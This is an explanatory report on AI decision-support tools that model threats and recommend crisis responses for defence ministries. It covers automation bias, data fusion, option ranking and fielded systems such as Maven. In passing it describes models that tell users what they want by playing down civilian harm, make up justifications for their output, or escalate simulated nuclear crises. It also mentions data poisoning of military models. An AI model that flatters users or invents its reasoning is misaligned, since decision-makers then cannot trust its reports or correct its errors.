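# AI systems that model threats and recommend crisis responses in defence ministries, and the risk of trusting them over human advisers

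## What are these systems, and what does it mean to over-trust one?

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and proposes assessments or actions, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects. Defence ministries and military commands use these systems to spot crises early and plan a response. The systems draw on news reports, social media, satellite photographs, intercepted signals and supply records. Some follow rules that a programmer wrote. Others use machine learning, in which the program learns its own rules from examples. Some include a large language model, an AI system that learns from text and can summarise reports, answer questions or draft a plan.

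People still make the decisions, but they may decide badly if they act on a wrong recommendation, or if they give the software more weight than the officers, intelligence analysts, lawyers and diplomats whose job is to advise them. Most discussion of this risk conflates three claims, each of which could be true while the other two are false: that the output is wrong, that people follow wrong output, and that people trust a machine more than a human adviser.

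### From first report to ministerial decision

In an invented case, a NATO country learns that a neighbour has moved several brigades to within thirty kilometres of their shared border. The neighbour calls it an exercise.

Intelligence analysts usually see this first. In a practice called indicators and warning, they watch for signs that tend to precede an attack, such as troop movements, cancelled leave or blood supplies arriving at field hospitals. Here, the tanks and fuel trucks have arrived but the blood supplies have not. Software can already help at this stage by counting vehicles in satellite photographs, sorting local social media posts or alerting an analyst when rail traffic departs from its usual pattern.

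A warning does not commit anyone to a response. Under NATO's crisis procedure (NATO, 2011), the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, can respond to a first warning by dropping the matter, asking for closer watch and more information, considering diplomatic, political and precautionary steps, or ordering a full assessment. Suppose the government in the example orders a full assessment.

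Analysts and diplomats now try to establish what is going on. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Good Operation* (2018), a handbook that grew out of the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war, gives officials a checklist of questions, including what is happening now, what might happen next and what the government should do. The ministry wants the answers to draw on diplomatic reporting, open sources and academic work as well as intelligence. An ambassador, for example, may know that the neighbour's president faces an election and needs a show of strength, which satellite photographs would not reveal. To judge what might happen next, officials map the paths events could take and estimate the probability and impact of each. Forecasting software produces the same kind of estimates.

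Military planners, meanwhile, work on responses. They call each complete option, with its forces, timing and supplies, a course of action. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), teams draft several and put each through five tests:

- The time, space and resources at hand make it possible.
- The likely gain is worth the likely cost, including casualties and public reaction.
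- It is complete and fits allied doctrine.
- It differs enough from the other options to give the commander a real choice.
- It accomplishes the mission.

The staff repair or reject any option that fails. If time allows, they play out the remaining options against the opponent's most likely and most dangerous moves, then compare the results and recommend an option. The commander weighs the recommendation against personal experience and judgement, and may accept it, change it, merge two options or ask the staff for a new one. In the border case, the planners might propose reinforcing the river crossings, dispersing aircraft to other bases, or staging an exercise well away from the frontier. Software can draft such options, check whether there are enough trains and fuel, and run far more simulated exchanges than staff could by hand.

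Lawyers work alongside the planners. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *JDP 3-46* (2018), legal advisers help commanders and staff follow the law of armed conflict when planning and carrying out operations, and make them aware of other law that applies. For example, someone must decide in advance whether a platoon may shoot down a drone that crosses the border.

The minister then gets a short paper setting out a few options, with their risks and costs. Doing nothing should be one of the options, and British officials are supposed to start by assuming that the answer has no military component. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) described the staff work behind such papers, drawing on his own service in the Pentagon, the White House and the intelligence agencies. A requirement arrives, someone assigns it, staff analyse the problem, they produce a paper, course of action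 or decision brief, and they follow it through. He thinks automation could help at all five stages. If he is right, a minister could read a paper that software had helped produce at every stage, with no easy way to tell which sentences the software first generated.

### Describing, forecasting, recommending

Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, gives navigation apps and online shop recommendations as everyday examples of decision-support systems. He argued that such tools do not make decisions but often strongly influence them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, separates three functions: describing a situation, forecasting what comes next and recommending a response. One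 system may do any or all of them.

In the border case, a description would be that 140 tanks are at the railhead, 60 more than last week. A forecast would be that there is a 30 per cent chance of an attack within ten days. A recommendation would be to move two battalions to the river by Thursday.

A person can check the tank count against the photograph, but judging what the count means is harder. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, illustrates this with China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024. Taiwan reported heavy air and naval activity, and governments in the region watched it for signs of escalation. Although they could see a good deal of the activity, they still had to judge its purpose.

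Forecasts therefore need a different kind of trust. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as where a shell will land, from predictions about people, such as what a general will order. Predictions about people are uncertain because the models are poor, data about real wars are scarce and the enemy is trying to deceive. Some of that uncertainty would remain however much data the system had.

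A recommendation combines a forecast with a judgement about what the country wants and what it will risk to get it. It is also the hardest output to evaluate afterwards, because nobody finds out what the rejected options would have led to. The ICRC urged particular caution about tools that predict or recommend.

A single system can also combine the three jobs in one output. A simple tool labels a vehicle as armoured, while a more ambitious one identifies it as an enemy tank with 85 per cent confidence and proposes long-range artillery. Staff once took those steps separately, and someone could object at each. Holland Michel was concerned that users of a merged system can only choose whether to rely on it.

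How easily a user can check a system's answer depends partly on the underlying technique. A rule-based tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed gives the same answer every time, and an officer can repeat the sum. A machine-learning system can handle problems that nobody knows how to write down as rules, but its user may not be able to tell why it produced a given answer.

### Autonomous weapons and targeting software

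An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish these weapons from decision support by how harm comes about. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier attacks, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. In the ICRC's view, a system that feeds information to a weapon is still decision support as long as a human decides. The difference can depend on a setting. In the American Patriot air-defence system's manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage, and in its automatic mode, the system does.

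Software that picks individual targets is decision support for the narrow question of which person, vehicle or building to attack. It may, for instance, put someone on a list because their daily movements resemble those of known suspects. The minister in the border case faces the broader questions of whether an attack is coming and what to do about it.

Most of the public evidence comes from targeting. Targeting kills people directly, so governments and researchers treat it as a high-risk use, and reports from Gaza and Ukraine have given them cases to debate. Diplomats could already discuss it in the long-running United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Interest has continued, and *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covered a Washington hearing on the subject in September 2026. Use by senior leaders is harder to document,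 and there may have been less of it. In mid-2025 Blanchard and Bruun judged that AI support for setting an operation's overall aims was probably still more an aspiration than a reality, although wargames that used AI might shape those aims indirectly.

The targeting evidence is informative about how people behave when a computer gives them an answer and they have little time to decide. It is much weaker evidence about a decision that a cabinet makes once, over several days, after hearing from people who disagree.

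### Why ministries want them

The most obvious reason to use these systems is that sensors, phones and public websites produce more material than any staff can read, so warnings can go unread.

These systems can also save time. Holland Michel cited an experiment, published in 2003, in which a planning tool called ICCES cut one process for developing courses of action from 16 hours to 20 minutes. That figure doesn't measure the quality of the plans, but in a crisis, staff could use the fifteen hours saved to consider more options, or they could decide sooner. The ICRC noted that slowing down is a recognised way of reducing civilian casualties, and that at the strategic level the response to a machine's analysis could avoid a conflict or escalate it. Governments also create some of the time pressure themselves. The UK Ministry of Defence tells its officials to worry when politics or military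 planning, rather than events in the world, is shortening the time for a decision.

The record of human advice is not good enough to serve as a gold standard. The ministry's summary of the Chilcot report lists groupthink, a poor understanding of the situation in Iraq and too little foresight about what would follow the fighting. It also warns officials about optimism bias, the habit of planning for the outcome one hopes for. Chatham House, the London policy institute, found similar problems in decisions about Afghanistan. Ministers took little interest in the military planning for the 2006 Helmand deployment, and nobody consulted them when British forces moved into the north of the province, which changed the whole operation. In 2009 Downing Street doubted the military need for reinforcements but agreed to send them to prevent hostile press briefings by the military. Ministers, officers and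 civil servants had no shared understanding of how they should work together.

Supporters of these systems hope that software, which does not tire and has no career to protect, will correct for fatigue, stress and bias in the people who use it. This hope is reasonable, and real staffs, with their failings, are the right comparison. It is less clear that a tool cures groupthink. A forecast that contradicts the prevailing view might make people reconsider, but one that supports it gives them a number to cite. Armed forces already have a human remedy in red teaming, where an independent group attacks the prevailing view. The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2024) describes the purpose of red teaming as correcting faulty judgements before they become fixed in the minds of key decision-makers.

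### What over-trust means

Automation bias is relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. It has two forms. A person may act on wrong advice, as when the software reports an imminent attack and the duty analyst passes the warning up although the photographs on her desk show troops packing to leave. Or a person may miss something the system did not flag, as when nobody checks a railway because no alert appeared for it. The ICRC observed that over-reliance is especially likely when the output fits what the user already expects.

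Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting automated advice that is more reliable than the alternative. For example, a logistics officer might see the software misjudge one convoy and return to his own fuel estimates, even though the software's were more accurate in four exercises out of five. Canter listed both distrust of valid machine output and automation bias under stress as dangers for Pentagon staffs. A safeguard against one can easily worsen the other, since an officer who has learned to doubt every alert will also doubt the true ones.

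An organisation should want calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is at the task at hand. An analyst with calibrated trust accepts the system's tank count on a clear day, checks it by hand when it is cloudy, and gives little weight to the same system's estimate of what the neighbouring country's president intends.

A single episode can rarely show whether someone trusted a system the right amount. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to alert his superiors when a computerised warning system reported an American missile launch. He correctly believed the alarm was false, but his choice would have looked very different if the missiles had been real. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes Petrov as the person everyone has in mind when they call for a human in the loop, meaning someone who must approve an action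 before it happens. It argues from an incident that came to light in September 2026 that such a person is no guarantee. Judging whether people trust a system too much requires evidence from many decisions, including cases where the system was right, and a record of how often it is right.

Following bad advice from a machine also doesn't show that a person prefers machines. In a hypothetical experiment with invented figures, three groups of 100 officers all see the border case when no attack is coming.

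| What the officers receive | Officers who wrongly choose to mobilise |
|---|---|
| The raw reports only | 20 |
| The reports and a false warning from software | 55 |
| The reports and the same false warning from a senior analyst | 70 |

The software has misled officers, because 35 more of them mobilise than would have without it. Yet they defer to the analyst even more. An experimenter who ran only the top two rows could report that officers follow wrong machine advice, but would have no grounds for saying that they trust it more than a colleague's. That claim requires the bottom row, where the wording and evidence stay the same and only the adviser changes. None of the rows shows how often such software gives false warnings, which would have to be measured by comparing its forecasts with events.

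Preferring the software to a human adviser can be sensible. If the software has been right nine times in ten on a certain kind of question and the analyst six times in ten, an officer has good reason to lean towards the software. The preference becomes over-trust when it is stronger than the software's record justifies, or when the officer extends it to questions that the software does not answer well.

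Ministers seldom receive advice from software and from human advisers separately, as participants in an experiment do. If an analyst used the software to write her warning, a minister who trusts her is relying on both. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) to examine how to communicate AI-assisted intelligence to decision-makers.

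## How are public sentiment, satellite images and supply data turned into a recommended response?

Turning raw reports into a recommendation takes four stages. First, software collects material and converts it into comparable data, such as scores or counts. Second, it combines the data and estimates how likely an attack is. Third, it drafts possible responses, and fourth, it ranks them. Many tools cover only one stage, and staff do the rest by hand.

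*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an ambitious system that takes in sensor reports, images, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units, weather, supply records, orders, briefing slides, social media, commercial data feeds and military chat channels. The system keeps all this in one continuously updated store and gives each user a different view of it. An air defender sees approaching aircraft and the units that could intercept them, while a supply planner sees which units are about to run short. A senior commander sees unusual behaviour by the opponent, with an assessment of the risk and suggestions for deterring it.

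Ukraine's defence AI chief expects the advantage in war to go to the system that has more data, understands it better and proposes solutions (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). More data helps only if it is accurate and the system counts each piece once, and both conditions are hard to meet.

### Public sentiment

Sentiment analysis is the automatic scoring of text for attitude or emotion. In the border case, an analyst might want to know whether people in the neighbouring country are turning against hers. A program gathers posts, articles and broadcast transcripts that mention her country, and translates them if it can't score the original language. The crudest method counts words from a list of positive and negative terms. A machine-learning classifier learns to score text from thousands of examples that people have labelled. An analyst can also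 ask a large language model whether a post is hostile, and to whom.

Some countries' newspapers are hostile all year round, so the program compares each day's score with a normal level. Suppose 12 per cent of posts are hostile on a usual day and the share rarely moves by more than three points. A day at 27 per cent would set off an alert.

A few hundred bots can trigger that alert. If people normally write 10,000 relevant posts a day, 1,200 of them hostile, then 500 automated accounts each publishing four hostile posts a day would raise the hostile share from 12 to about 27 per cent (3,200 of 12,000), even if nobody in the neighbouring country had changed their mind. Filters can remove accounts that post identical text at the same moment, but a language model can give every bot its own wording. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, warned that Chinese counterintelligence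 organisations could use generative AI to mislead Western analysts and make open sources less valuable.

Irony can also mislead the program. If a resident writes "How kind of the army to park its tanks on our football pitch", a word count would suggest warmth towards the army. Machine translation can remove the cues that a native speaker would notice. The program may also mistake the target of anger, since a furious post about the border could be aimed at the writer's own government.

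Propaganda is harder to handle because state television is a poor guide to what the public feels, but a sudden, coordinated change in its tone may mean that the government is preparing people for war. A program that averages state broadcasts with private posts makes both public feeling and that change in tone harder to detect. CSET lists social media among the sources of skewed military data, along with deception and uneven sensor coverage. People who post online are also an unrepresentative sample of the public, especially where criticising the government can lead to prison. Even a perfect measure of public anger would be modest evidence that an attack is coming, because the president gives the order and may ignore the public or be trying to distract it.

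The 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, a US crisis-response force, used a tool of this kind while deployed in the Pacific for much of 2024. In DefenseScoop's *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific*, its officers said that software from Vannevar Labs filtered foreign media for mentions of the unit and summarised how those media portrayed it. Captain Kristin Enzenauer said that officers presented the results to commanders "probably biweekly". The unit also used generative AI to condense situation reports.

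The officers' account shows that commanders received such summaries, but it includes no accuracy figures, so it is little evidence of whether the summaries were right. Summaries are also easier to check than predictions, because a commander who doubts a summary of last week's newspapers can ask someone to read them, while nobody can look up whether an attack will happen next week.

In November 2026 the German armed forces were planning to spend €50 million on a tool that would automatically analyse online images and videos as well as text, according to Militarnyi's *Germany to Invest €50 Million in AI-Powered OSINT Intelligence* (2026). The parliament's budget committee had yet to review the purchase.

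### Satellite images, signals and tracking

To build an object detector, people draw boxes around tanks, trucks and aircraft in thousands of images and label each box. The program learns which patterns go with which label. Given a new image, it returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score.

Change detection compares two images of the same place. The software aligns them so that each building lines up in both, corrects for the angle of the sun and the season, and marks what differs. It can also count the objects in each image and subtract, which is how the software in the border case found 60 more tanks at the railhead than the week before. But if cloud covered a third of the railhead in the earlier image, some of those 60 may already have been there. Radar satellites can capture images through cloud and at night, although these are harder to interpret.

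A detector works best on images like those it was trained on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a classifier trained on European or winter scenes that then has to find tanks in a desert. Another may be trained on sharp images but receive only blurred ones in wartime. The confidence score does not reliably reveal the problem, because it can be high even when the label is wrong. According to Arthur Holland Michel's ICRC report, the score reflects how closely something matches patterns the system has encountered before, which is an imperfect guide to whether the label is right. An inflatable decoy that looks exactly like a tank should therefore receive a high score.

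An opponent can also interfere earlier by corrupting the data the system learns from, a technique called data poisoning. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, find this especially worrying when armed forces depend on commercial models whose inner workings they cannot inspect.

Intercepted signals are useful even when nobody can decipher them, because analysts can still record where a transmitter is, when it is active and which other transmitters answer. Software learns the usual pattern and flags departures from it, such as a new headquarters radio near the border. It does the same for ships and aircraft, using the identity, position and course that most large ships and airliners broadcast to plot their tracks. It might flag a tanker waiting outside a naval base, or a cargo ship whose signal vanishes for six hours.

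Crews can switch off or falsify these broadcasts, and armies can transmit fake radio traffic, so a careful analyst checks a track against a radar image or a sighting. A missing signal is also ambiguous, because a brigade that stops transmitting may be hiding its preparations or may have finished its exercise and gone home.

Some tools forecast movements as well as track them. Holland Michel described a system that could predict a convoy's destination from its size, speed and direction. This works well enough when the road has only one plausible destination. But if the road leads first to a training ground and then to a border crossing, the movement data are the same for both destinations until the convoy passes the training ground.

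### Supplies on both sides

An army that intends to fight for weeks needs far more fuel, ammunition, transport and repair capacity than one on a short exercise. Analysts can estimate some of this by counting fuel trucks, following trains and looking for workshops. Suppose the brigades across the border would burn 300 tonnes of fuel a day in combat, and the depots and trucks near them hold about 900 tonnes. They could fight for about three days without resupply. That much fuel would suit an exercise or a raid better than a long invasion.

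The estimate depends on the accuracy of its inputs. If the true stock could be between 600 and 1,500 tonnes, the estimate is two to five days, and an undiscovered depot could change that range. A system that displays only "three days" hides this uncertainty, which is the most useful part of the analysis.

The same arithmetic applies to a country's own forces. *Beyond Targeting* sets out how the US Army keeps its artillery supplied with ammunition:

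1. Staff forecast how much the guns will need, given the planned targets, the pace of operations and the enemy's situation.
2. Units report what they hold, what they have used and what they expect to need over the next one to three days.
3. Staff check these reports, find out what is available along the supply chain and write an order.
4. They plan the delivery, which means finding vehicles and safe routes and coordinating with the commanders whose areas the convoys will cross.

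The unit reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and staff handle much of the coordination by voice, email and chat. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose extending the Maven Smart System, an American platform best known for targeting, so that it always holds an up-to-date draft order for a commander to review. Nobody has built this extension, and they do not expect programming to be the hardest part.

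The hardest part is getting the data. A scheduling tool might find two F-35 aircraft and two free pilots for a mission, but if the pilots' training records remain with their squadron, it cannot check whether they are qualified to fire the missile the mission requires. Units often guard such records because they fear that outsiders will misread them or find mistakes. Over the past twenty years, American forces have become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of friendly units in near real time, but they have made relatively little progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, truck drivers and spare parts. A commander could therefore have detailed information about the opponent's tanks but only a vague idea of whether his own can move.

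### From separate reports to one probability

Data fusion means combining information from different kinds of source into one assessment. The first step is deciding which records concern the same thing. Suppose a satellite photographs a train carrying tanks at nine o'clock, a resident posts a video of tanks passing through a station at half past ten, and an intercepted message mentions a special freight service that morning. These records could describe one train, two or three.

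Software compares the time, place and description in each record and calculates how well the records match. It undercounts the tanks if it merges records of two different trains, and counts the same tanks twice if it fails to recognise one train in two records. Combining sources can correct the weaknesses of individual ones, but Holland Michel's ICRC report points out that every source also brings its own errors, and that combining them can increase the total uncertainty.

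Once the system has linked the records, it can update a probability. It starts with a base rate, which is how often an event happens in general. Suppose 1 per cent of military build-ups like this one lead to an attack. Each new signal then shifts the estimate according to how much more often it appears when an attack is coming than when none is. Cancelled leave, for instance, might precede 50 per cent of attacks but occur in only 10 per cent of build-ups that end peacefully, which makes it five times as likely when an attack is coming.

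The calculation, known as Bayes' rule, is simplest with odds. A probability of 1 per cent is odds of 1 to 99. Each signal multiplies the first number by five, so three signals change the odds to 125 to 99. The probability is then 125 / (125 + 99), or about 56 per cent.

This multiplication assumes that the signals are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether an attack was coming, seeing one signal would not make the others more likely. Reports that copy each other violate this assumption, which changes the answer drastically.

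| Where the three signals come from | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 125 to 99 | about 56% |
| Two of them repeat one report | 25 to 99 | about 20% |
| All three repeat one report | 5 to 99 | about 5% |

A program can easily miss that several reports share one source. For example, a resident films a train, a news site writes about the video, and an allied intelligence service cites the news site in a classified report. The three items differ in format, language and secrecy, so the program may treat them as independent confirmation. To count them correctly, it has to trace each one to its origin. Sources that never copied each other can also be dependent, because one event may have caused everything they report. A large exercise would produce loaded trains, busy radios and cancelled leave at once, and three witnesses could report them separately.

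The factor of five is an estimate. If each independent signal were only three times as likely before an attack, the final probability would be about 21 per cent. With a factor of eight, it would be about 84 per cent. Analysts have few past attacks from which to estimate these factors, and they also have to choose the right comparison. Loaded tank trains may be five times as likely before an attack as in an average week, but hardly more likely before an attack than before a large exercise. If the neighbour says it is holding an exercise, the second comparison applies, and the trains are only weak evidence of an attack.

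The system should also count missing signs. In the border case, no blood supplies have reached the field hospitals. Suppose that blood arrives before 80 per cent of attacks and in 10 per cent of other build-ups. It is then missing before 20 per cent of attacks and in 90 per cent of other build-ups. If this sign is independent of the rest, its absence lowers the probability of an attack from 56 per cent to about 22 per cent. A system that reacts only to alerts would never make that adjustment. The adjustment is justified only if someone could have detected the blood arriving, because otherwise the lack of a report is not evidence that the blood is missing.

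### Drafting possible responses

The oldest way to generate a course of action is with templates and rules. A program stores outline plans, such as reinforcing a border or evacuating citizens, and fills in the units, routes and dates. A rule might trigger a proposal to reinforce whenever three or more hostile brigades come within fifty kilometres. An officer can see which rule produced the proposal and challenge it. However, a real crisis rarely resembles the one the programmer had in mind, and adding a rule for every exception is impractical. Some rule-based tools from the 1980s became impossible to maintain as the rules accumulated, according to a source that Holland Michel cites in his ICRC report.

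Optimisation takes a goal, a set of limits and the things planners can vary, and searches for the plan that best meets the goal within those limits. Suppose the government wants 240 vehicles at the river as soon as possible. It has four trains, each carrying 30 vehicles and making one trip a day, so the move takes two days. Staff could work that out on paper, but they would struggle with dozens of trains, a bridge that closes at night, a fuel shortage and another unit that wants the same wagons.

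Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco observe that parcel companies solve the same mathematical problem every day, though without an enemy attacking their vehicles. Air operations are a more complicated version. Planners have to match weapons to targets, aircraft to weapons and crews to aircraft, then add escorts, refuelling and radio frequencies. The ideal combination is often unavailable, so they have to start again. The American planning cycle for this takes 72 hours, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War.

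A planning tool optimises only for the goal that someone gives it. In Holland Michel's example, operators set a tool to put speed above everything else in an area where civilians are present, when reducing harm to them should have come first, so even the fastest possible plan might be the wrong one.

A simulation tests a draft plan by moving both sides' forces, adding delays, breakdowns and bad weather, and repeating the exercise thousands of times. The modeller can use measurements to estimate how long a column needs to cross a river, but has to assume how a neighbouring country's president will respond. If the modeller assumes that the president backs down 80 per cent of the time when NATO reinforces the border, reinforcement will succeed in about 80 per cent of the runs. Running the simulation ten thousand times makes that figure more precise but doesn't improve the assumption behind it.

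Simulations also leave things out. Holland Michel noted that a tool limited to 50 enemy vehicles would be inaccurate in a battle with 100, and that no model reproduces the decisions of every soldier and civilian. Some programs learn by repeatedly playing a simulated game, and they have found unexpected strategies in Go and StarCraft. When Holland Michel wrote, nobody had shown that this ability would carry over to a real war.

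Large language models can draft a complete option, but they draw on patterns in text, so a fluent paragraph about rail transport may not be based on a count of the available trains. A better design connects the model to an optimiser. The model turns an officer's request into inputs, the optimiser does the calculation, and the model describes the result. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* describes intelligence tools that Chinese developers have built around language models. These tools reportedly process data, write reports, answer questions and make recommendations.

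*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, sketches how such a tool might work in a targeting operation. It combines intercepted conversations, satellite images and civilians' posts into a ranked list of targets, and an analyst asks for ways to strike one of them. When new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already in the area. The system offers one, flags that the available bomb has a larger blast radius, and updates its estimate of civilian harm. The officers and their lawyer can then weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes.

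In this scenario the software shows the downsides of a change. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also describe how it could hide them. A model may give users the answers they want, such as by playing down civilian harm that would complicate the mission. A model that developers have rewarded for following existing doctrine may plan badly against an opponent who fights in unfamiliar ways. Researchers have seen broadly similar failures in experiments with advanced models, including a tendency to escalate simulated nuclear crises.

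### Ranking the options

To rank its drafts, a system can score each one on several criteria, multiply each score by the criterion's importance weight, and add up the results. Suppose it gives two responses to the border crisis scores out of ten. Option A sends two battalions to the river. Option B disperses aircraft to other bases and stages an exercise well away from the border.

| | Deterrence | Avoiding escalation | Supply |
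|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Option B | 5 | 8 | 8 |

One government cares most about deterrence and sets the weights at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Option A gets (0.6 × 9) + (0.2 × 3) + (0.2 × 6), which is 7.2. Option B gets 6.2, so the system recommends A. Another government is more worried about starting a war by accident and chooses 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Option B now gets 7.1 and Option A gets 5.4, so the system recommends B.

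Both governments have the same intelligence, options and scores. Their recommendations differ because they disagree about how much risk of escalation to accept in return for deterrence. That is a political judgement, and this system expresses it as weights. If supply keeps its weight of 0.2, the recommendation switches when deterrence reaches a weight of about 0.49. A staff officer who enters 0.5 instead of 0.45 therefore changes the recommendation from option B to option A. The officer may not realise that this choice settles the main question facing the minister, who sees only the ranking.

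The scores also involve judgement. Giving option A a 3 for avoiding escalation requires an uncertain forecast of what the neighbour's president will do. Under the first government's weights, raising option B's deterrence score from 5 to 7 would put it ahead, by 7.4 to 7.2. Holland Michel's ICRC report mentions the simpler danger that an operator enters the wrong priority value, and describes threat and priority values as abstractions of how dangerous or important something really is.

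Adding up scores also lets a strength compensate for a weakness. Option A can win despite scoring poorly on escalation because it scores so well on deterrence. A government that considers some risks unacceptable needs a cut-off instead. If it rejected every option that scored below 4 on escalation, it would rule out A whatever the weights. Legal limits should also be cut-offs, because a plan's deterrent value can't make it lawful.

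Finally, the software can rank only the options on its list. If it drafts only troop movements, it will never score a telephone call between the two presidents. A tool made for military planners may therefore reverse the British starting assumption that the response will be non-military, without anyone deciding that it should.

### What language models add, and what can get lost

Language models make these systems easier to use. An officer can ask which unit would run out of fuel first if two battalions moved to the river, without writing a database query or phoning several offices. The model can then draft the situation report, put it into the required format and shorten it for a minister. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say language models could also produce versions of documents that are safe to release to allies. They favour narrow jobs like this, where a model is less likely to make things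 up, over one large system meant to do everything.

Each time someone condenses a report, however, they may leave out details a reader needs to judge it. Suppose the satellite photographed the railhead at nine on Monday morning, through thin cloud. The detection software counted 140 tanks. An analyst who checked the image thought the number was between 110 and 150 and suspected that some were recovery vehicles. A colleague who has followed the neighbour's army for years thought the movement matched its annual exercise.

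A language model summarises their notes as "About 140 tanks have arrived at the railhead." On Thursday the minister reads in another summary that 140 tanks are massed at the border. The minister doesn't know that this is a three-day-old count from one cloudy photograph, that the true number could be 110, that an experienced analyst expects the tanks to go home, or that some of them may have left on Tuesday.

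Human staff also leave things out, but a minister can ask the analyst what she omitted and why. Asking the model is less reliable. CSET warned that language models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications, so a model asked for its reasoning may give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it produced the sentence.

Confidence is particularly hard to preserve. One number cannot express the uncertainty about where a tank is, how fast it is moving and what its crew will do next. Holland Michel found no generally accepted standard for conveying even one kind of uncertainty. In a summary, "85 per cent confidence" may refer to the identification of a vehicle, but a reader may take it to mean the chance of an attack.

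A model's training can filter out dissent before anyone writes a summary. Recorded Future argued that Chinese military analysts risk becoming less objective if they use models built to conform to Communist Party ideology or trained on ideologically biased reports. A model trained mostly on any ministry's past assessments is likely to reproduce that ministry's usual view, including when a dissenting minority was right.

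Losing track of sources can also cause the double counting described in the fusion example. If the system files Thursday's summary in its own database, next week's search may return both the summary and the photograph it was based on. Without a record that one came from the other, the program can count one observation twice. Repeating this error a few times could raise a 5 per cent estimate to 56 per cent without any new evidence about the neighbour.

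Developers can prevent much of this by keeping each claim's origin and date attached to it. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's scenario, every entry on the list carries its sources and a confidence level. Someone still has to look at them, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that officers, who have learned to double-check what they hear, will do so less if they believe the system has already cross-checked everything.

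Britain's Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information and does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents, according to a freedom of information request reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). Leaving checks to staff can work when the person using the model knows the subject and has time. But if a model-drafted paragraph turns out to be wrong, the ministry has no central record to help it find other papers that may have repeated it.

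## Which defence ministries use such systems, and for which decisions?

The United States, Ukraine and Israel use decision-support systems in war, and NATO's operational headquarters have begun to use one. Britain is still building its main system. Most documented uses are for targeting, and fewer are for planning. There is very little public evidence of such software advising a minister or head of government in a crisis.

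In the border case, choosing which gun should fire at a particular tank would be tactical targeting. Working out how to move two battalions to the river with enough fuel and air cover would be operational planning. Ministers would decide whether to send the battalions, and whether to telephone the neighbouring country's president first.

| System | What it produces | Main users | Level | Status |
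|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System (United States) | Marked targets, ranked strike options, a shared map | Military commands, Joint Staff | Targeting, some planning | In service |
| Thunderforge (United States) | Draft plans and simulations of them | Regional commands | Planning | Prototype |
| NATO's Maven | A shared map, planning data | Operational headquarters | Planning, targeting | In service, still spreading |
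| Digital Targeting Web (Britain) | Targets matched to weapons | Commanders | Targeting | In development |
| Delta (Ukraine) | A shared map, fire missions | Units and headquarters | Targeting, some planning | In service |
| Gospel (Israel) | Recommended buildings and sites to strike | Intelligence analysts | Targeting | In service |
| Sanjay (India) | A shared surveillance picture | Brigades up to army headquarters | Targeting, some planning | Fielding planned for 2025 |

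### Maven in the United States

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its combat forces. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, an American data-analysis company, became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, is one of the fullest public descriptions of the resulting software. It draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

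Maven shows drone and satellite video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst checks the label. The software then ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike the target by factors such as distance, fuel and time. The user picks one, sends the order and watches the result in the same program.

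Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven had gone from identifying a target to "coming up with a course of action". He was talking about ways to strike a target, so his remark is not evidence that Maven can plan a complete response to a crisis.

Maven also includes a large language model, which lets officers ask questions in ordinary English and search documents they have uploaded. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that such models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible responses. Those tasks are much closer to the minister's problem in the border case. The public evidence that Maven can do them is mostly remarks like Batir's and demonstrations by Palantir, which sells the software. In a 2023 demonstration, Palantir showed an invented battle and features it had not yet delivered.

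The model behind these features was Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" of it, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which obliges Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from products they use in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged the label in court. When CSIS wrote its explainer, nobody outside the department knew which company's model would replace Claude. A change of model matters for calibrated trust because officers who have learned where one model tends to fail would have to learn this again for the next.

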